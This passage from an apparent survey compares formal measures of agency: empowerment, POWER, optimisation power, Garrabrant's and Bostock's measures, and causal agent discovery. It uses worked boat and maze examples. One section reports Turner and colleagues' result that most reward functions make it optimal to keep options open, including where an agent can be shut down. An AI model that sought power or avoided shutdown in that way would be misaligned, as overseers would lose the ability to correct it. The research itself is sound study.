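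The two measures can disagree when inaction is not among the options. Suppose the rudder jams hard to the left, so the boat enters the left channel on 80% of trips whatever the pilot does with the wheel. The total variation distance from the outcome with a free, untouched rudder is still 0.7. But the pilot's empowerment is 0, because all her remaining options lead to the same distribution. Empowerment can't be positive when every option matches the inaction baseline, since two different distributions can't both equal it.

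It would be odd to credit the pilot with 0.7, because the difference in where the boat goes comes entirely from the jam. The difference from inaction would also be 0 if we redefined doing nothing as taking her hands off the wheel of this jammed boat. Empowerment gives 0 without that redefinition, as long as we have listed her options correctly.

### A ring world with a budget

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a single-author preprint by Ioannis Tsiokos, is partly about getting that list right. It describes agency as counterfactual difference-making under constraints. Its condition for agency is that at least two feasible ways of acting lead to measurably different futures, so it compares actions with each other rather than with inaction. Its measure of agency is empowerment.

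The experiments simulate an agent that can move left or right around a small ring of positions. Noise can damage the agent, the agent can repair itself, and its actions may use up a budget. For a chosen number of steps, Tsiokos lists every sequence of actions that the agent's starting budget allows and computes the capacity of the channel from these sequences to the agent's final position. He calls this capacity *feasible empowerment*.

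Two tests check for false positives. One is the single-action system mentioned earlier, which scores 0 bits. In the other, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 bits if the modeller treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the modeller mistakes it for the agent's choice. The formula can't reveal this error, because calculating empowerment means assuming that someone could set whatever we call an action.

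Tsiokos then varied the agent's skill across three levels, with no penalty for acting and the outcome measured after two steps. Median empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. Higher skill in this model means only that moves slip less often, so the rise confirms that the measure responds to reliability but isn't a discovery about learning.

The horizon mattered more than one might expect. In one version of the world, the effect of a move depends on a clock with two phases, so moving left then right can end somewhere different from moving right then left. After one step, median empowerment is 1.05 bits both with and without the clock effect. After two steps, it is 1.66 bits with the effect and 1.12 without it, so testing only single moves would have missed the additional control.

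When Tsiokos switched off the costs of actions, median empowerment at two steps fell from 1.66 to 0.79 bits. This is hard to interpret because adding options can never reduce a channel's capacity from a given state. The two versions must therefore differ in more than the options available.

Tsiokos notes that the experiments use a toy world and that all the figures depend on the chosen outcome. A system with high empowerment can still be aimless, and one with very little empowerment can pursue a goal single-mindedly. He also assumes the list of actions and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, rather than discovering them. He makes no claim about consciousness or real organisms.

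### A maze in which knowledge adds options

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to classify systems as having zero, intermediate or high agency. Their example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, right or down to a cue, an arrow that points towards the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it keeps getting the cheese or the shock there, whatever it does next.

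| Situation | Distinguishable results | Empowerment | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck in an arm | 1 | 0 bits | Zero or low agency |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.58 bits | High agency |

At the start, the agent has three actions, but they count as only two options in calculating empowerment. Going left and going right each give an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they have the same outcome distribution and count as one option. Once the agent has seen the arrow at the cue, the arms count as separate options because one leads to cheese and the other to a shock. The third option is to return to the cue and see the arrow again.

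Visiting the cue changes what the agent knows, but the maze and the agent's abilities stay the same. Wilson and colleagues compute the channel from the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do, and call the result *subjective empowerment*. Someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.58 bits for the maze from the start, so the difference between 1 and 1.58 bits depends on whose knowledge we use. Using the agent's beliefs also helps with the earlier example of the safe, because to someone who doesn't know the combination, every untried sequence has the same tiny chance of working, so choosing among them gives her no control over whether the safe opens.

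The labels describe situations better than they describe systems. All three rows of the table describe one agent at different moments, and it would move from intermediate to zero agency just by walking into an arm of the maze. Wilson and colleagues suggest that AI systems with zero agency respond only to physical constraints, while those with high agency call for social norms and the shaping of their preferences, but three values from a three-action maze can't support that claim.

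They also consider a version of the measure that takes preferences into account. A footballer with the ball can send it to many places, but if she wants to score and is in front of an open goal, she has only one option, so her *actual* empowerment is smaller than her *potential* empowerment. Strictly applied, the actual version would give an agent that loves cheese 0 bits throughout, since it always visits the cue and then the cheese. An agent that knew exactly what it wanted would then have no agency, which is a good reason to prefer the potential version.

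### Counting value instead of bits

Another way to bring in preferences is to average over many of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count, and V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can expect. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

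POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts the total, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average reward per step.

Suppose every state has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random and independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can also move once to any of several states and stay there, a patient agent gets close to the highest available reward, which averages 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

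Suppose the boat stays for good in whichever channel it enters. It has an 80% chance of entering the channel the pilot aims for and a 10% chance of entering each of the others. The expected reward is then 0.1 times the sum of all three rewards plus 0.7 times the reward of the channel she aims for. The sum averages 1.5 and the best of the three averages 0.75, so her POWER is 0.15 + 0.525 = 0.675. A boat that drifts or has a jammed rudder has a POWER of 0.5, and one with a perfect rudder has 0.75. Unlike empowerment, POWER is not zero for a system without any choice, because a drifting boat still receives the average reward. The pilot's steering adds 0.175 to the drifting boat's 0.5.

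POWER depends on the rewards we average over. If only the middle channel is ever worth anything, a boat with a pilot and a boat with no one aboard both get 80% of its value. Turner and colleagues note that some choices of rewards can even give a dead end the highest possible POWER. Their main results therefore concern most reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

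Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that POWER handles control over time better than empowerment. In one example, an agent can collect a reward along the way and still choose whether to pursue a later one. A measure that looks at a single future step can miss this because it ignores what happened before that step. The thesis suggests that empowerment might overcome the problem by treating the whole sequence of states as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that a sequence of sensor states could replace the single reading. The real difference is that POWER accounts for value, so it can count one large improvement for more than several trivial ones, whereas empowerment counts only whether the results differ.

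### Options nobody would use

Empowerment therefore seems to reward options that nobody would use. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, turn this suspicion into a proof. In their example, a person has three steps in which to act and might have any one of four goals. A robot can set up her surroundings in two ways:

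- *It unlocks a board of seven switches and blocks the way to every goal.* At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes eight possibilities. Over three steps this comes to 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, and she can't attain any goal.
- *It opens the way to the goals and freezes the switches.* She can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps or not reach one at all. That makes thirteen possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, and she can attain every goal with certainty.

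A robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, and we can make the gap as large as we like by adding switches or steps. The result also holds if we count only end states rather than whole histories. Three steps are enough to produce 64 arrangements of the board, or 6 bits, whereas the four goals and the starting point make five end states, or 2.32 bits.

POWER can have the same problem. If we draw a random reward for every state, including every arrangement of the switches, a patient agent with the board can choose the best of 128 draws and gets about 0.99 on average. With the goals open and the board frozen, it has five draws and gets about 0.83. POWER is higher with the goals open than with the board only if we average over rewards for goals.

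Defenders of empowerment can accept the result and deny that it counts against empowerment as a measure of agency, because the person at the board can choose among many futures, even if they are dull. Klyubin and colleagues took much the same view when they imagined an agent that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Maximising empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. On this reply, the example shows that empowerment is a bad objective for an assistant, but it may still correctly describe what someone can do. The reply is consistent, but it implies that someone locked in a room with a large enough box of switches has more agency than someone free to leave.

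Changing what counts as an outcome seems better. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes in its definition of empowerment a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent wants to control. If the outcome is which goal the person reaches, the switchboard gives her 0 bits and the open route gives her 2.32. Wilson and colleagues ran into the problem in a widely used software version of their maze, where observations include the agent's position. All three actions lead to different observations from the outset, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. They built a simpler maze to avoid this, and they similarly suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about.

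This answers the objection, but it makes empowerment depend on goals, and much of the measure's appeal was that it didn't need them. We now need a list of goals the person might have, though we don't need to know which one she has. Measuring the difference from inaction has the same weakness, as in the case of the scratched nose.

An agent can have many distinguishable options without being able to get what it wants, even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, for goals that exclude one another, the ability to attain them guarantees a minimum of empowerment, but empowerment does not guarantee the ability to attain them. They also generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and counted every outcome as a goal. When they ranked situations within the same environment by empowerment and by attainment, the two rankings had an average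 correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that they always agreed.

Part of the gap comes from how a person actually behaves. Suppose someone has wired the pilot's wheel backwards without telling her. When she wants the left channel and turns the wheel left, the boat enters the right channel on 80% of trips and the left one on only 10%. Her empowerment is still 0.66 bits, because her actions are as distinguishable as before. Her POWER is still 0.675, because it is calculated for the best possible use of the wheel, which would include turning it the wrong way. We can detect the fault only by comparing where the boat goes with where she wanted it to go.

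## Measuring agency as making preferred outcomes more likely

The pilot whose wheel is wired backwards makes as large a difference as any other pilot, but in the wrong direction. If the fuel tank explodes, the river looks nothing like it would have otherwise. The explosion's difference from inaction is therefore close to the maximum, but it hasn't steered the boat anywhere. This suggests that a difference shows agency only if it favours outcomes the agent prefers. To measure agency this way, we need both a baseline and a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

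### How improbable success would have been

The usual formula comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, divides by the number of possible outcomes and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If one in a million outcomes ranks that high, the result is about 20 bits. His example is a Toyota Corolla. Some arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a faster or safer car, so the design isn't optimal. But almost none of the arrangements are cars at all, so only a tiny fraction rank as high as even an ordinary car.

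Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), published a month later, Yudkowsky describes the quantity as the improbability of the event "in the absence of optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) puts an explicit baseline into the formula:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x, under the baseline)

Suppose the pilot prefers the left channel to the middle one and the middle one to the right, and the baseline is letting the boat drift.

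| Channel entered | Baseline chance of doing at least as well | Optimisation power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10% | 3.32 bits |
| Middle | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Right | 100% | 0 bits |

If we only counted channels, the middle one would be worth 0.58 bits. It is worth less here because a drifting boat nearly always does at least that well.

To score an action, we average over its possible outcomes. Steering left is worth 0.8 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 0.15 ≈ 2.67 bits. Steering right is worth 0.35 bits, although it differs from inaction by the same amount. The pilot with the backwards wheel also scores 0.35 bits when she tries to go left, so this measure detects a fault that empowerment does not.

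Leaving the rudder alone averages 0.45 bits. The average is above zero because a drifting boat enters the left channel on one trip in ten, which scores 3.32 bits, and no outcome has a negative score to offset this. If the outcomes form a continuous range without ties, drifting averages 1.44 bits, whatever the ranking.

Subtracting the score for inaction removes the credit for luck. Steering left then scores 2.22 bits, leaving the rudder alone 0 and steering right −0.11. The corrected score compares the same two distributions as before, but it can be positive or negative because each outcome now has a value. It still can't separate skill from luck on a single trip, because a boat that drifts into the left channel scores the same 3.32 bits as one steered there.

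The most an agent can score depends on how improbable its preferred outcome was to begin with. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that cares only that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. The same machine would be among the most powerful agents imaginable if power were measured by difference from inaction. The directional view ignores side effects by design, but this makes an agent with an easy goal look weak.

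The number of bits doesn't measure effort either. Another reader compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the output must be all ones or all zeros. In the second, the output must sound like a good song when played as an MP3 file. Only two outputs solve the first task, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second task has far more solutions, so success is worth less, even though a few lines of code can solve the first. Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because we see the pattern at once. Someone who tried outputs at random, and learned only whether each one worked, would find it harder than the second. He treats impressiveness as a separate and more complicated quantity. That seems right, but it means that a high score may reflect an easy task that nobody else would have done.

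### From a ranking to a utility function

We can't weigh risks using only a ranking of outcomes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares an agent that achieves the best outcome half the time and the third-best otherwise with one that achieves the second-best 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. We can't tell which has done better without knowing how much better each outcome is than the next.

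Expected optimisation power still gives an answer because its formula turns the ranking into numbers, but these numbers come from the baseline, not from how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. The left channel scores 3.32 bits because boats rarely drift there, even if the pilot barely prefers it to the middle one.

The obvious remedy is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever action has the higher expected utility. The unit and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the agent's preferences, so it shouldn't change a measure of agency either.

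*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore sets up the problem with a default distribution *p*, a distribution P_a for each action and a utility function *u*. The default can describe what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. If the utilities in the boat example are 2 for left, 1 for middle and 0 for right, expected utility is 1 for drifting, 1.7 for steering left and 0.3 for steering right.

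*Towards Measures of Optimisation* first tries to adapt Yudkowsky's formula so that the second-best of three outcomes counts for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The new formula replaces the default probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of default expected utility that comes from them, measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome. A drifting boat has an expected utility of 1, and the left channel contributes 0.2 of it, so entering that channel is worth log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

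This formula doesn't solve the case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing, so with three outcomes the best two always account for all the expected utility, and the second-best is worth 0 bits however good it is. The formula is also sensitive to outcomes that never happen. If we add "the boat sinks", with a utility of −100 and a probability of 0, the score for entering the left channel rises from 2.32 to 3.31 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* identifies this weakness but says that a sufficiently bad outcome makes the score arbitrarily low, when it actually pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure. The objection holds in either direction, because an outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score.

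Wentworth gets bits from utilities differently, by converting the utility function into a probability distribution in which an outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code suited to that distribution. The equivalence is exact, but one bit is just one unit of utility. Steering left gains 0.7 bits with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and 7 bits with utilities of 20, 10 and 0, although both sets express the same preferences.

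Alex Altair, who has written several studies of optimisation, suggested a formula that measures improvement relative to the starting point. Here, that is the gain in expected utility divided by the size of the default expected utility. Steering left scores 0.7/1 = 0.7, but if we add 9 to every utility, the same action scores 0.7/10 = 0.07. Altair now thinks that optimisation needs only a ranking. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says that agents do need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. On his view, natural selection optimises without being an agent, so a measure of optimisation would not be enough to measure agency.

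### What the requirements leave over

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which appeared in August 2023, approaches the problem from the other end. It lists what a good measure should do and works out which formulas qualify. There are six formal requirements:

- *Continuity.* A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Yudkowsky's measure breaks this rule. If we gradually raise the utility of the middle channel from 1 to 2, entering the left one stays worth 3.32 bits until the two tie, and then its value drops to 0.15.
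- *Invariance under scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should change nothing.
- *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same constant to every utility should change nothing.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action that leaves the agent exactly as well off on average as the default should score 0.
- *Strict monotonicity.* Higher expected utility should always mean a higher score.
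- *Convex-linearity.* If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score should be the average of theirs. This holds exactly when we can score each outcome separately and then take the average.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should provide information that expected utility doesn't, and irrelevant details such as the impossible shipwreck should not distort it.

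The central result is that the six formal requirements rule out almost every measure except expected utility. By convex-linearity, the score is the average of numbers assigned to the outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these numbers must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers can do this only if one is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. The zero requirement fixes the shift, so only the scale is left to choose. One option is to divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between two chosen outcomes. If these are left and right, steering left scores 0.7/2 = 0.35.

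Calling this an impossibility result is a slight overstatement, because the conflict depends on the seventh requirement, which is informal. The sequel concedes that a cleverer choice of scale might still lead to something interesting. For example, we could divide by the standard deviation of utility under the default, which is about 0.45 for a drifting boat. Steering left then scores about 1.57, meaning it raises expected utility by 1.57 times the typical variation between trips. This measure is sensible and isn't affected by impossible outcomes, but it is undefined if the outcome under the default is certain.

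The requirements also strictly contradict each other in the special case where all the utilities shrink to zero. Invariance under scaling keeps the score the same as they shrink, but at zero the agent is indifferent to everything, so the zero requirement makes the score 0. Continuity therefore fails at that point. Leaving out agents with no preferences, as the table below does, avoids the problem.

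| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Utility-weighted version | Altair | Garrabrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuity | No | No | Yes, unless default utility is 0 | Yes |
| Invariance under scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convex-linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

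Some critics would give up strict monotonicity instead. One reader imagines a woman who wants to maximise her income and can either take a menial job or get away with robbing someone at gunpoint. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery is harder to carry out. That requirement is wrong if the measure should show how hard a result is to achieve, but if it should credit only effort that serves the agent's goals, the robbery should score lower.

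### The least disturbance that would have done as well

The last column of the table is a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, which gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anyone wants, and asks how much of that disturbance was necessary. If an action raises expected utility, its score is

min over q of D(p‖q), where q has at least as much expected utility as P_a.

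Here q ranges over all possible outcome distributions, including ones that no available action would produce. The KL divergence is from the default to the alternative, the reverse of the usual order.

Steering left changes the default distribution by 2.1 bits and gives an expected utility of 1.7. The smallest change that gives the same expected utility is 1.24 bits, which results in about 72% left, 27% middle and 2% right, so the pilot's score is 1.24 bits. The other 0.86 bits of change are unnecessary, because steering left takes more boats out of the middle channel than it needs to and leaves too many in the right one.

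An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, whose size is the least disturbance that would restore expected utility to its original level. Steering right scores −0.45 bits. This score measures accidental damage. For an agent deliberately trying to make things worse, the sequel suggests measuring the least disturbance needed to do as badly, which is 1.24 bits for steering right.

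Garrabrant's and Yudkowsky's measures can rank two agents differently. Suppose that on another river a drifting boat is equally likely to enter each channel, and the utilities are 4 for left, 3 for middle and 0 for right. One pilot always enters the middle channel. Another enters the left channel half the time and the right channel the other half.

| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
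| Drifting | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Always middle | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Half left, half right | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.02 bits |

Yudkowsky's measure ranks the gambler first and the steady pilot last, even below a drifting boat. Subtracting the score for drifting wouldn't change the order. The gambler scores so high because the left channel ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show how little better it is than the middle one. Garrabrant's measure ranks the steady pilot first and counts the gambler as making things slightly worse, which is surely correct given these utilities.

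Giving up convex-linearity means that a single outcome no longer has a score. We can say how many bits steering left on this river is worth, but not how many bits a particular arrival in the left channel was worth. Mixing actions also has odd effects. On the original river, a pilot who steers left on a random half of her trips and drifts on the others scores 0.33 bits, about a quarter of the 1.24 bits she would score by always steering left.

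A perfect rudder causes a worse problem. If steering left always succeeds, the only distribution that does as well puts all its probability on the left channel, and the divergence from the default is infinite. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence would solve this and give the pilot 3.32 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's figure for entering the left channel. Garrabrant's idea also works with other measures of disturbance, so the infinite score is a reason to choose a different measure rather than abandon the approach.

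### How strongly a target responds to a disturbance

We may be able to measure steering without a utility function. According to *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. But one influential attempt, *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines it as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances on the way. A thermostat qualifies, because the room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window.

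J. Bostock, writing on the forum LessWrong, turned resistance to disturbances into a number. His measure divides the world into a possible optimiser and everything else, and compares three versions of events:

1. In the original version, some later quantity, such as the room's temperature an hour from now, has the value *w*.
2. In the second version, we slightly change something at the start and let the optimiser react. The later quantity is now *x*.
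3. In the third, we make the same change, but the optimiser does exactly what it did in the original version. The later quantity is now *y*.

The score is

Op = −log |(x − w)/(y − w)|,

taken in the limit of ever smaller changes. It is positive if the optimiser's reaction shrinks the effect of the disturbance, zero if the reaction makes no difference and negative if it amplifies the effect. The measure is local in that it applies to one disturbance, one later quantity and one course of events.

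In the linear system from earlier, suppose the state grows by 10% at each step, and an agent pushes back by 20% of the current state. A small disturbance then shrinks by a tenth at each step. After ten steps it is 0.35 times its original size, compared with 2.59 times if the agent's pushes had not changed in response to the disturbance. The score is log₂(2.59/0.35) ≈ 2.9 bits. If the system damps disturbances without the agent's help, the agent's score is zero.

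Bostock's main example is a thermostat that brings a room from 35 degrees to 25. At each step it changes the temperature by 1% of the gap it has just measured. After a thousand steps, its reaction has reduced a small initial disturbance by a factor of about 25,000. A thermostat that responds twice as strongly gets twice the score. Adding large, regular temperature swings from outside does not change the score.

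A more realistic thermostat has a maximum power. While the room is far too hot, it cools at full power whatever the exact temperature, so a small disturbance doesn't change what it does. Its score is then zero, even though it is cooling at full power. The score becomes positive only once the room is close enough to the target for the thermostat to adjust its power. Bostock avoids this problem by adding up the effect over a range of starting temperatures. The total is about 20 for one thermostat and about 10 for another with half the maximum power, which matches the intuition that the first is stronger.

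He also tested the measure on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that can behave chaotically. When he treated one variable as the optimiser, the score was usually negative in the chaotic case, because the variables tended to amplify one another's disturbances. It was also negative in a case where all three variables settled to zero. A system can therefore converge on a single state even when the part treated as the optimiser works against that convergence.

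The baseline in Bostock's third version is not inaction but whatever the optimiser would have done without the disturbance, which may be a great deal. A pilot who turns the rudder hard left and holds it there has 2.67 bits of optimisation power, but she scores zero on Bostock's measure if she ignores every gust. We also can't tell from the measure whether she wants the boat to go where it is going. It captures what she holds steady, which is a reasonable guide to preference for a thermostat but less so for a person stuck in a habit.

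### Preferences that fit anything

Every other measure in this section requires knowing what the agent prefers, and almost any behaviour optimises *some* preference. If the fuel tank explodes, we can say that the tank "wanted" each splinter to land exactly where it did. The explosion then has enormous optimisation power, because that pattern of wreckage would practically never occur by chance. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the first comment on *Optimization*. He said we might explain any behaviour this way unless the range of possible preferences is narrow enough, but added that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

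Yudkowsky answers that an attributed preference must help us to predict. In terms of message length, a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must save us more bits in describing what happens than the statement itself takes.

The exploding tank fails this test. In a code suited to the baseline, an outcome with baseline probability 2^-n takes at least n bits to describe, so a preference for this exact wreckage takes as many bits to state as it saves. The same is true of a random-looking string produced by thirty coin tosses. A mind that wanted this exact string would have 30 bits of optimisation power, but describing its preference would also take 30 bits.

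The pilot passes this test, given enough trips. Recording her trips takes an average of 3.02 bits each in a code suited to a drifting boat, but 0.92 bits in a code suited to a pilot steering left. The saving of 2.1 bits per trip is again the KL divergence from inaction. Stating which of the six possible rankings of the channels is hers takes about 2.6 bits, and stating how reliably she succeeds takes a few more. After one trip, we have saved fewer bits than we used to describe her preference, but after a hundred we have saved about 200 bits overall.

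A jammed rudder that sends 80% of boats left would save just as much, and describing the jam doesn't require any preference. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore adds the condition that there is no better description that doesn't mention optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. We need preferences when we can predict the result but not the steps towards it. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can be confident that it will win without knowing what moves it will make. With the pilot, we would look for trips on which the wind varied and she moved the rudder differently each time, but the boat still went left.

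This also answers a reader who asked whether the principle of least action makes physics infinitely intelligent. According to the principle, moving bodies follow paths that minimise a certain quantity (or at least make it stationary), so planets seem to optimise perfectly. But the ordinary equations of motion predict the same paths step by step, so we gain nothing by attributing a goal to the planets.

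The condition makes agency depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as we predict a machine, and would have no need to attribute preferences to it. Whether we attribute a preference therefore depends on what else we can predict, but the score doesn't shrink as we learn about the agent, because it is based on how likely the outcome is without the agent. Suppose a room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy if we don't put a cleaning robot in it. A robot that tidies the room scores 11 bits, however well we understand the robot, and we could check that figure by experiment, with and without the robot. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worries that the measure also depends on the observer, since someone who knew exactly how an agent worked would never find its results surprising. That objection confuses the probability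 of the outcome with the agent present and its probability without the agent.

A high score is also not always evidence of an agent. Yudkowsky argues that highly optimised results strongly suggest an optimiser, but another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that this depends on what an optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result this good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 cases.

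The appeal to simple preferences works best for familiar agents. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to want similar things and that most agents' preferences last longer than our observations of them, so we can infer a preference from some of the evidence and test it on the rest. He thinks we could sometimes recognise optimisation in alien machinery of unknown purpose. If we found cables made of an extraordinarily good superconductor, we could infer that something designed them to carry electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for. But that inference relies on a goal that many different agents would share. One commenter on *Optimization* warns that for a system with goals unlike ours, we have to justify the limits we place on what it might prefer. Message length alone doesn't justify those limits, because a preference that takes one word in our language might take a page in another.

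## Measuring agency as adapting to what one's actions do

Three boats each enter the left channel on 80% of their trips. One has a pilot who wants to go left. Another has a pilot who turns the wheel left out of habit, regardless of where she wants to go. The third has nobody aboard and a wheel tied to the left. Compared with a free, untouched rudder, all three have a total variation distance of 0.7 and, for anyone who prefers the left channel, the same optimisation power.

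Now suppose a mechanic reverses the linkage between wheel and rudder and tells everyone. The pilot who wants to go left turns the wheel right and still reaches the left channel on 80% of her trips. The other two boats reach it on only 10% of theirs.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of test to define agency. They define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. They take the idea that reasons move an agent to act from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were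 wider.

The firm and the pilot both have to find out what their actions do. The pilot in the earlier example kept turning the wheel the wrong way because someone had wired it backwards without telling her, but she was still an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that come before an agent settles on its policy from changes that come afterwards, when it can no longer adapt, and only the earlier changes can test for agency.

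An agent can also learn about a change by trial and error. If the pilot turns the wheel left and the boat goes right, that outcome is eight times as likely with a reversed linkage as with a normal one. If she at first gave a reversal one chance in a thousand, she would need four such trips in a row before turning the wheel the other way made sense.

### Turning mechanisms into variables

Kenton and colleagues make this test precise by adding a *mechanism variable* to the causal model for each ordinary variable. It describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In the boat example, the mechanism variable for the channel is the table of percentages, which depends on the linkage and the currents. The mechanism variable for the wheel is the pilot's policy. Reversing the linkage changes the table, and if the policy changes in response, there is a causal arrow from the channel's mechanism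 variable to the wheel's.

Causal models usually rule out such arrows because they assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For example, the altitudes of towns vary from country to country, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature stays the same. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for an agent's policy, because the policy depends on how the agent's surroundings work.

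In practice, repeated trips distinguish the two kinds of variable. The wheel's position and the channel can differ on every trip, while the linkage and the policy describe a pattern over many trips. To change a mechanism, an experimenter must change it on every trip and give the agent time to learn. The experimenter can then measure the policy by observing many trips after the learning has stabilized.

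### Finding the agent in a mouse experiment

In the main worked example in *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

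Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The better choice changes if we move the cheese or make the ice so treacherous that the mouse usually slips:

| | Cheese usually on the right (q = 0.9) | Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse usually goes where it aims (p = 0.75) | Go right | Go left |
| Mouse usually slips the other way (p = 0.25) | Go left | Go right |

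There are six variables. Three are ordinary ones: the mouse's choice, its position and its utility. The other three are their mechanisms: the mouse's policy, the ice (p) and the placing of the cheese (q). Nobody tells the procedure which variable is a decision or what the mouse wants. It works as follows:

1. *Draw the arrows.* For each pair of variables, hold the other four fixed and change one of the pair. If the distribution of the other changes, draw an arrow to it. This gives seven arrows. The choice affects the position, which affects the utility, and each mechanism affects its own variable. The remaining two arrows run from the ice to the policy and from the placing of the cheese to the policy.
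2. *Test why the policy responds.* Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random, and let the mouse learn this. It stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The utility has no further effects to remove, so the arrow from the placing of the cheese survives this test. Next, make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It now stops responding to the placing of the cheese too, so it was responding because its choice had an effect. An arrow that survives the first change and disappears under the second is *terminal*.
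3. *Label the variables.* A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something an agent values to the policy for a decision. Here the only one runs from the placing of the cheese to the mouse's policy. The choice is therefore a decision, finding the cheese is its goal, and the position is neither.

The second change in step 2 matters because one mechanism can respond to another even when there is no agent. Suppose a clockwork mouse stands on a board that tips towards the cheese, so the mouse always rolls that way. Its direction depends on where the cheese is, but it would roll the same way even if its direction had no effect on whether it got any cheese.

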